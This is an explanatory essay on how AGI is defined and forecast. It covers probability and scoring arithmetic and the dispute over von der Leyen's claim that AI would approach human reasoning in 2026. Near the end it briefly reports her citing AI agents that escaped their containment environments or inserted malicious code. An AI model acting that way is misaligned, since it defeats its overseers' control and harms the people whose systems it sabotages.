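# Scientific evidence about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and how regulators should act under uncertainty

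## What artificial general intelligence means and what a forecast of it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. The term distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote AGI into its charter in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Several of its rivals now pursue the same goal.

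There is no generally accepted definition of AGI or test for it, but governments have begun to ask when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes this question as having moved from speculation into strategy and policy. The paper, from the American policy research organisation RAND, reviews forecasting methods using existing findings and adds no new data. Language models wrote most of the text, and the human authors checked it against the sources.

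People arguing about AGI often conflate three questions: whether it is possible, when it will arrive, and what will follow if it does. A person's answer to one settles little about the others. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), argues that current kinds of language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. But he does not think human-level AI is impossible, and in 2024 he expected it to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Others, whom Sarma and colleagues call economic sceptics, may expect very capable systems soon but still expect the economy to change slowly, because regulation, factory building and the reorganisation of firms take time. The RAND review contains hardly any outright denial that AGI is possible, and the most doubtful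 camp it describes expects AGI in the 2050s or later.

### The definitions that forecasters use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each step. The definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". This is harder to measure than economically valuable work, which economists can at least try to count because it has a price and a customer.

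The table below compares the charter's definition with others that appear in forecasts, mostly as Sarma and colleagues report them. AI Impacts is a research group that surveys AI researchers. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work |
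| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the AI Impacts surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour, in the same surveys | The question concerns whole occupations, where HLMI concerns tasks |
| HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom worded it (2016) | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| "Weak" and "strong" AGI, on Metaculus | A system passes a fixed list of checkable feats; some versions include robotics |
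| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (Greenblatt, 2024) | A system matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, learning new skills included |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, 2016) | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

These definitions differ widely. A system that did most professions as well as an average practitioner would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but could fall well short of Greenblatt's, which starts at the level of the best surgeon or lawyer. It might also cost more than the people it replaced, in which case it would fail the AI Impacts test too. The label HLMI is itself ambiguous, because one definition refers to "most professions" and another to "every task". The RAND review gives both wordings in different chapters. Even closely related questions can yield very different dates. In the 2023 AI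 Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Unlike a survey question, a Metaculus question must eventually be resolved, so its writers have to list feats that an outsider can verify. Sarma and colleagues observe that any such list is narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and that narrower targets are easier to hit. They think this probably makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those from expert surveys. A Metaculus date is best read as a forecast of when AI will achieve the listed feats.

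Two groups of researchers have tried to replace the single threshold with a measurement. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris et al., 2024) describes progress by degrees, and one of its scales is how autonomously a system works. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes as its standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition long supported by psychological testing. It then scores AI systems using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. These scores date from October 2025 and so predate the models of 2026.

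Forecasters can extrapolate a percentage like this, which they can't do with a definition like "most economically valuable work." But the percentage depends on how heavily abilities such as memory and mathematics are weighted relative to each other. A well-educated adult is also a much lower standard than the best professional in each field. People could still disagree about whether a system that scored 100% could replace anyone.

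Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), arguing that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They name six traps, and the two most relevant to forecasting are an illusion of consensus and a licence for bad science. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the co-authors, set out the argument from his own perspective in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025).

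Salvaggio recounts a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, in which the definition of AGI shifted from a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to one that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that a calculator would meet the second definition. Executives' definitions also differ. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000.

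The complaint about bad science follows from the vagueness. If nobody has said what AGI is or how to measure it, a company can present almost any improvement as a step towards it, and no result could count against the claim. The other four traps concern the choice of goals:

- People treat AGI as a neutral technical aim when it carries political choices.
- Money and available data, more than merit, decide which goals researchers adopt.
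- Hard decisions wait for a future system to solve them.
- Most of the public has no say.

These objections are to AGI as a goal. Even if the goal is vague, a well-specified milestone can still have a date. "Every task, better and more cheaply" is demanding and hard to verify, but it is clear enough that two people can disagree about when it will happen. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument. They accept that AGI is imprecise, but say forecasters should state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities at once.

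### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three of them. Capability arrives when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that ability is part of products and workflows that many people use. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

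For example, a computer scientist might predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting a capability and the economist is forecasting a transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, reported that its median panellist expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of transformation and gives no date for AGI.

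The length of the gaps between the stages is disputed. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software needs no new wiring. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a production line around electric motors, so ChatGPT's rapid spread is weak evidence that deep economic change will come quickly. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment, which electricity could not do.

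An AI model can have abilities that its developer has not made public, so judging the model by what the public can use can miss them. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but kept its most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Ina Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The stage that matters to a regulator depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous ability can do damage before it is widely used. They say policy on jobs and education can be tied to economic effects, which take longer to build up and are easier to watch. They also warn that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however it is defined. In RAND exercises in 2024 that simulated the arrival of AGI, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically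 with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

### Uneven abilities

People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be reasonably good at others. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, and researchers describe them as having a "jagged frontier", a phrase from a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. In the Live Science article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that current systems are very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at commonsense reasoning. He thinks a true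 AGI would have to be good at all cognitive tasks.

This makes partial progress hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues write that a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Suppose a job consists of ten kinds of task and a system does eight of them better than the person who holds the job. The other two might be separate chores, such as visiting a site and signing a form, which an employer could give to one person while the system does the rest. Or they might be remembering what a client agreed to last month and noticing that a figure cannot be right, which are part of every hour of the job. In that case the system cannot take over the job, though it still scores eight out of ten. The score also does not show whether the missing abilities will come with the next model or need a new invention.

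Some researchers conclude that "when will AGI arrive?" has no answer, because no single quantity rises until it reaches the human level. Sarma and colleagues think this goes too far. If AGI means doing all tasks at the level of a human expert, it arrives when the weakest ability reaches that level, even if progress is uneven. The objection does apply to definitions that use the word "most", because two observers can agree on every score a system has achieved, weigh the tasks differently, and disagree about whether it does most of what people do.

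### The claims of September 2026

That disagreement became public with GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried, Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and no single threshold, according to a business commentary on Mondaq. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

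Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated the OpenAI team. ASCII.jp reprinted the post in *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), together with Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Huang also wrote that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His financial interest does not make him wrong, but he gave no definition of AGI and no argument beyond the pace of OpenAI's releases.

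The evidence that drew the most attention was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with one software setup and 62.7% with the standard one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said it was not claiming AGI. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize's reason was that the games are closed and bound by rules, unlike the real world.

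Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, objected on other grounds. According to *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he argued that so large a conclusion needs a clear definition and convincing evidence that the system meets it. Marcus's own definition uses ten tasks, drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts. They include writing a screenplay of Oscar quality, drafting a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Very few people could do even one of these, so a system could match Müller and Bostrom's typical human long before it met Marcus's much higher standard.

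OpenAI's charter is a fairer standard for Brockman's claim, but the published results do not establish that claim. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating a workflow of several steps. Both tests sample office work, and "most economically valuable work" extends far beyond the office. Such scores could support the claim only if compared with the results of people who do the same jobs for a living. Marcus's demand for a definition and matching evidence is therefore reasonable, whatever one thinks of his ten tasks. The claim that "AGI has arrived" does not contradict a forecast of "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047", because Brockman and Huang never claimed that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

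### What a date with a probability attached says

A forecast such as "AGI in 2040" leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. A fuller forecast is a probability distribution, which divides the forecaster's belief among all possible arrival dates, including "never". Forecasters usually state it cumulatively, giving for each year the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which that probability reaches 50%.

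Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, use the same definition of AGI and would both answer "2040" if asked what year it will arrive.

| Probability of arrival by | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Ben | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

A regulator deciding whether safeguards must be ready by 2030 faces a one in twenty chance of AGI by then if Ann is right, and one in four if Ben is. Ben also gives a one in five chance that AGI will come after 2100 or never. His forecast has a median date but no average, because "never" has no year to include in one.

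Ann's and Ben's forecasts also change differently as years pass without AGI. Let F(t) be the probability of arrival by year t. If year s has passed without AGI, the probability of arrival by a later year t becomes (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)). Suppose 2035 ends without AGI. Ann's probability of arrival in the next five years is then 30/80, or about 38%, and Ben's is 10/60, or about 17%. Ann's median moves only to 2042 or 2043, while Ben's moves to about 2075 if his probability rises evenly between the years in the table. Both forecasts changed only because those years passed without AGI, so a later median doesn't prove that the original forecast was bad.

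The conditions attached to a forecast also affect its median. If someone asks Ben for his median assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, he must exclude the 20% probability he places beyond that year. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so his median becomes 2035, five years earlier than before, even though he has no new evidence.

OpenAI's charter contains a commitment that depends on a forecast of this kind. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. In terms of the table, the median for that project would have to be less than two years away. A single predicted year with no probability would not be enough to determine whether the condition holds.

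"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. If five experts name 2028, 2031, 2045, 2090 and 2150 as the year by which they see a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, the median is 2045, though no other answer is within a decade of it. A headline that gives 2045 as "the experts' forecast" leaves out the disagreement among the experts and each expert's uncertainty about their own date.

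This arithmetic works with any numbers a forecaster enters. Ann and Ben still need grounds for their 5% and 25%, and some researchers think nobody has grounds for such estimates.

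## The case that no scientific basis exists for a date

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). Six months later, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement because no science supported it. Other researchers go further and argue that nobody has grounds to give a date at all.

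### The claim for 2026 and its sources

Von der Leyen used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. She said that the Union commits 90% of the money at the start of each multi-year budget, and that less than 4% of the current one was flexible. AI was her example of a change that planners had not foreseen in 2019 and 2020. Right after her prediction for next year, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but it is hard to reconcile with naming a year. She did not define human reasoning, give a test for it or cite a source.

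The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence and waited about three months. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied that it had drawn on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning professor at the University of Montréal.

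The ICCL published the scientists' open letter on 10 November 2025. Its 73 signatories came from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later more than 200 people had signed, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. The signatories say von der Leyen relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and not on empirical evidence and formal proof (letter reprinted in part in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

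No forecast of a future event comes with a formal proof, so it is unreasonable to demand one. The signatories have a stronger argument about evidence. Three executives' expectations are not a measurement, and a Commission president who passes them on as what "we expect" gives them unwarranted authority. But the signatories name only Amodei, Huang and Altman. If L'Indipendente's list is right, they left out Bengio, the only person on it who does not run a company that sells AI or the chips it needs. His view is still only an opinion, but the charge of marketing does not obviously apply to him.

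The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, carefully check companies' claims about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the spokesperson also said responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios rather than guessing the future.

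The disclosure led to a second complaint. The ICCL found that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission said that its staff use AI in their daily work under human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link makes it harder to believe that anyone had carefully assembled the evidence before the speech, though it is not evidence about when AI will match human reasoning.

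### Scoring a claim that has no test

To score a forecast, an outsider needs an event that can be checked and a deadline, and preferably a probability. Von der Leyen gave only a deadline, 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether she was right even though the year is nearly over.

"Approach human reasoning" can mean almost anything from good results on hard puzzles to the ability to think through any problem a person can. A defender of von der Leyen could cite GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and a critic could cite the model's much lower scores under the standard setup and on automating office workflows. Both sets of figures are correct, and the speech gives no basis for choosing between them. The word "approach" also leaves the timing open, because a system can approach a level for decades without reaching it.

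The Commission's later explanation replaced the forecast with a comparison between progress and older forecasts. That comparison can be checked only if someone says which forecasts are meant and what they predicted, and von der Leyen never said who had forecast 2050.

A version that could be scored might have read: "There is an 80% chance that by 31 December 2026 an AI system will match the average graduate on this named test, using questions it has never seen." The most common measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast would score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happened and 0.8² = 0.64 if it did not, while a forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.25 either way. Another measure, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability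 the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

Even then, a single result would be weak evidence about the forecaster, because a person who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. It takes many scored forecasts to establish calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Whether AI forecasters can ever build such a record is one of the main points in dispute.

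### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a careful argument against trusting numerical forecasts in this field. The paper concerns the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not the date of AGI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies, but they think governments should not act on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom should give them a reason that does not rest on a hunch.

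They know of only three ways in which a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: induction, deduction and personal judgement.

Induction means estimating a probability from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for cars the choice might shift the estimate by only about 20%. It is harder to find a reference class for political events such as a country leaving the euro, although the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even these belong to wider classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, which is harder still, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan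 and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction means calculating an event's probability from a theory of how it happens. This works for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend the relation to impacts larger than any yet observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, then give the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough for agriculture to collapse. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI depends on invention and government, and nobody has comparable equations for those.

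The remaining option is subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. Narayanan and Kapoor call these numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers" and cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence. In this exercise, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, spent months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The table gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

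| Group | A quarter of the group was at or below | Median | A quarter was at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too near zero to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

They conclude from this that the estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. That figure compares the high end of one group with the low end of the other. The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, which is still a large gap after months of debate. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences of worldview. The participants' written reasons also included few quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed.

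Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are biased upwards. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Anyone unsure whether a probability is one in a million or 1% therefore does better to answer close to 1%.

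### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, so a good record cannot replace an explanation of such an estimate. They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each predict a different large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is therefore the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it takes about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of showing the better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

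According to their footnote, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, where ε is G's floor. With ε = 0.01, this gives 10⁸ and 10¹². These formulas omit the constant factors, which turn out to matter.

F's average advantage over all events is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, on the Brier score. The variance V of a single score across events is 0.25 on the logarithmic scale and about 0.04 on the Brier scale. For F to score better with 95% probability, the advantage d must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. If the two averages come from different events, this gives N = 2 × 1.645² × V / d².

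If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%. Only the remaining hundredth of the questions adds noise, so far fewer questions are needed.

| Forecasts needed from each | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's figures | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Recalculated, different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
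| Recalculated, same events | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

So on their own assumptions they understated the logarithmic figure by a factor of about twenty. But forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, which reduces the number needed to roughly 100,000 under either score, still far more than anyone will answer.

An organiser could use fewer questions by asking only about events to which G assigns exactly 1%, since these carry all the information and anyone can identify them before the outcomes are known. About 1,100 of the 110,000 questions are of this kind. Only five or six of those events would happen, so the normal approximation behind these figures is rough. A larger exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone says 1% about events whose true probability is one in a million, about 300 questions are enough, because the chance that 300 independent events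 at 1% all fail to happen is only about 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "empirically undetectable" is too strong, because in principle a test with several hundred rare events would detect it. But nobody has several hundred events that resemble extinction by AI, so the problem of the missing reference class remains. Their conclusion about extinction still stands, though the arithmetic adds less to it than one might expect from the size of the numbers.

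G's fault adds almost nothing to the case against dates for AGI, because it affects only probabilities below 1%, and the probabilities in dispute are usually much larger. Suppose the true chance of each of a series of milestones is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 10%. If they answer the same questions, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score after about 50 questions. In practice it would take more, because AI milestones are not independent. One unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen questions on the same day. This is an ordinary practical problem that a few years of questions could solve.

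### What carries over to dates for AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, are useful to policymakers because such events happen often enough for a forecaster to build a track record. They doubt AGI forecasts for a different reason, which is how AGI is defined. Over 1,300 Metaculus users had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it gave governments very little information, because the question defined parity by graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and exam results do not show whether a system can replace workers.

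A date for AGI is thus somewhere between a benchmark score and extinction, and their premises apply to it unequally.

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence only partly lack a reference class. Human extinction has no precedent, but AI systems have gained many abilities they once lacked, at dates researchers know. Those cases are evidence about how fast abilities improve. No system has yet gone from high scores to doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so forecasters have to use judgement about that last stage.

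Like the asteroid estimate, a forecast of AGI from measured trends takes a relation found in many small observed cases and extends it to something larger that nobody has observed. But astronomers have good reason to expect the relation between size and frequency to hold for larger rocks, whereas a trend in AI holds only as long as people keep paying for bigger models and finding better methods. The astronomers' calculation also includes a threshold, the energy at which harvests fail, while forecasters of AGI have to decide for themselves how high a score is enough.

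A bigger problem is that no accepted theory specifies how much compute, data or measured ability is enough for AGI. Several researchers have assumed that a system needs about as many computations as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation.

Subjective probabilities are easier to test for AGI's arrival than for extinction. People who disagree about extinction by 2100 may never learn who was right. A disagreement about AGI by 2030 has a much nearer deadline, and well before then both sides can see who was more surprised by each new model. The tournament participants' reasoning was weakest on the consequences of powerful AI, a problem that forecasts of when AGI will arrive can avoid.

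"No scientific basis exists for a date" can mean that no established method turns the available evidence into a date, the way astronomers turn impact records into odds. That is true, and it justifies the scientists' complaint, because von der Leyen had presented a year as though such a method existed. The phrase can also mean that no evidence bears on the date at all, so that 2030 and 2130 are equally sensible guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not establish this stronger claim, and their support for milestone forecasts counts against it.

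### Interest and hype

The signatories of the letter also objected to the Commission's sources. Amodei, Altman and Huang lead companies whose value depends on what investors expect from AI, and the signatories wrote that claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI" are tied to those financial interests. They warned that the Commission was helping to inflate a speculative bubble and weakening its own ability to regulate the companies it was quoting, as reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025).

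An interest of this kind makes a statement weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. If executives would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, their announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. If a scientist with nothing to sell would make the same announcement 60% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false, it should raise the estimate to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the signatories' objection should affect the listener. It removes most of the support that the executives' statements gave to 2026 and returns the listener roughly to their original estimate, but it gives no reason to expect AGI later.

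Shrishak and Birhane add that hype does harm. They point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which it said it expected the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also describe an "AI first" policy under which organisations should consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and a plan to triple the Union's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. As a warning, they cite Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024 and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023.

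The sentence in the AI Continent plan is direct evidence that talk of AGI has entered official documents. The evidence linking it to the spending is weaker. A government might want more data centres to store hospital records or to depend less on American cloud companies, whatever it thinks about AGI, and Shrishak and Birhane do not show that the Commission would have spent less if it had expected AGI in 2050. Their stronger point is that a public body that bases its plans on a forecast should be able to produce the forecast and the reasons for it, but the Commission took three months to name some people.

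In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again cited the industry's leaders. She said that the heads of the most advanced AI companies, whom she did not name, had told the EU it was time to slow down work on self-improving models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Soares and Jahangir (2026) note in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* that she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence the previous year, but now said that Europe did not need to build the most advanced models to benefit most from them.

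The argument from interest is harder to apply to this speech. People normally give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, and a request to slow down one's own industry looks like one. Combs notes that campaigners such as the ICCL accuse technology executives of spreading fear to present AI as a race between countries that governments can win through investment. The campaigners may be right, but if optimism and alarm both count as marketing, nothing an executive says would be informative, and politicians need some other kind of evidence. Von der Leyen did offer some in September, when she cited cases of AI agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them or inserted malicious code. Other people can investigate such cases, unlike the prediction that AI would "approach human reasoning".

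The September speech also shows that any date for AGI depends partly on what people decide to do about it. If the laboratories slow down, a forecast of 2030 may be wrong because of politics, even if it was right about the technology. A careful forecaster has to state whether the date assumes that development continues at full speed.

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of explicit probabilities point out that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both claims are forecasts of a kind. One reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise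 it.

Words also hide disagreement. Two officials may both call AGI by 2035 "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other 35%. Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair counterexample to the idea that numbers prevent such confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for the label. Still, everyone else could notice the confusion because she gave a number.

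Numerical probabilities also let other people check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, which is not possible with terms like "unlikely" and "very likely". Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance and a certain milestone in 2027 a 10% chance. If the milestone is reached, their probability of AGI by 2030 can rise to at most 50%, because 5% divided by 10% is one half. If they then announce 80%, at least one of their original figures must have been wrong.

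A series of forecasts can also be more useful than any one of them. Metaculus users' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single example, probably chosen because the forecasts succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object, with some justice, that wars have a reference class and that this question took only weeks to resolve. For AGI, the comparison works best with intermediate milestones, which also resolve quickly.

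Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, gives a different reply in *Science and speculation* (2026). She defends the sceptics' standards before she criticises them. She compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even though rumours about where a suspect was carry some information. Scientists likewise set aside arguments that would move a perfectly rational observer. They do so with good reason, because everyone has biases, and rules such as peer review and replication let people with different starting beliefs agree on the facts. These rules also make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. By Cotra's reckoning, a scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years to emerge, and the first report of the UN's climate panel came 94 years after his estimate.

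The example shows that a speculative claim can be right long before scientists accept it, but not how often that happens, since people have forgotten the speculative claims of 1896 that came to nothing. Arrhenius also had a physical mechanism from which to calculate, which forecasters of AGI lack. And he estimated how much warming a given amount of gas would cause, whereas they are trying to estimate when something will happen.

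Cotra worries that researchers studying AI will not have eighty years, or even two, to gather evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with early-2025 tools and found that they seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed the work they submitted to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. The method was sound when they designed it, but within a year the tools had changed too much for it to work. A reader who relied only on the published trial would have had accurate information about tools that were no longer in use.

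She does not conclude that governments should lower their standards. She thinks a general loosening of the role of science in policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible rules for AI. For this reason she was more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her fears, though she strongly disagreed with them about the risk itself. She hopes researchers can reach a working consensus quickly, because each new model gives them more to test, but she gives no probability that this will happen in time.

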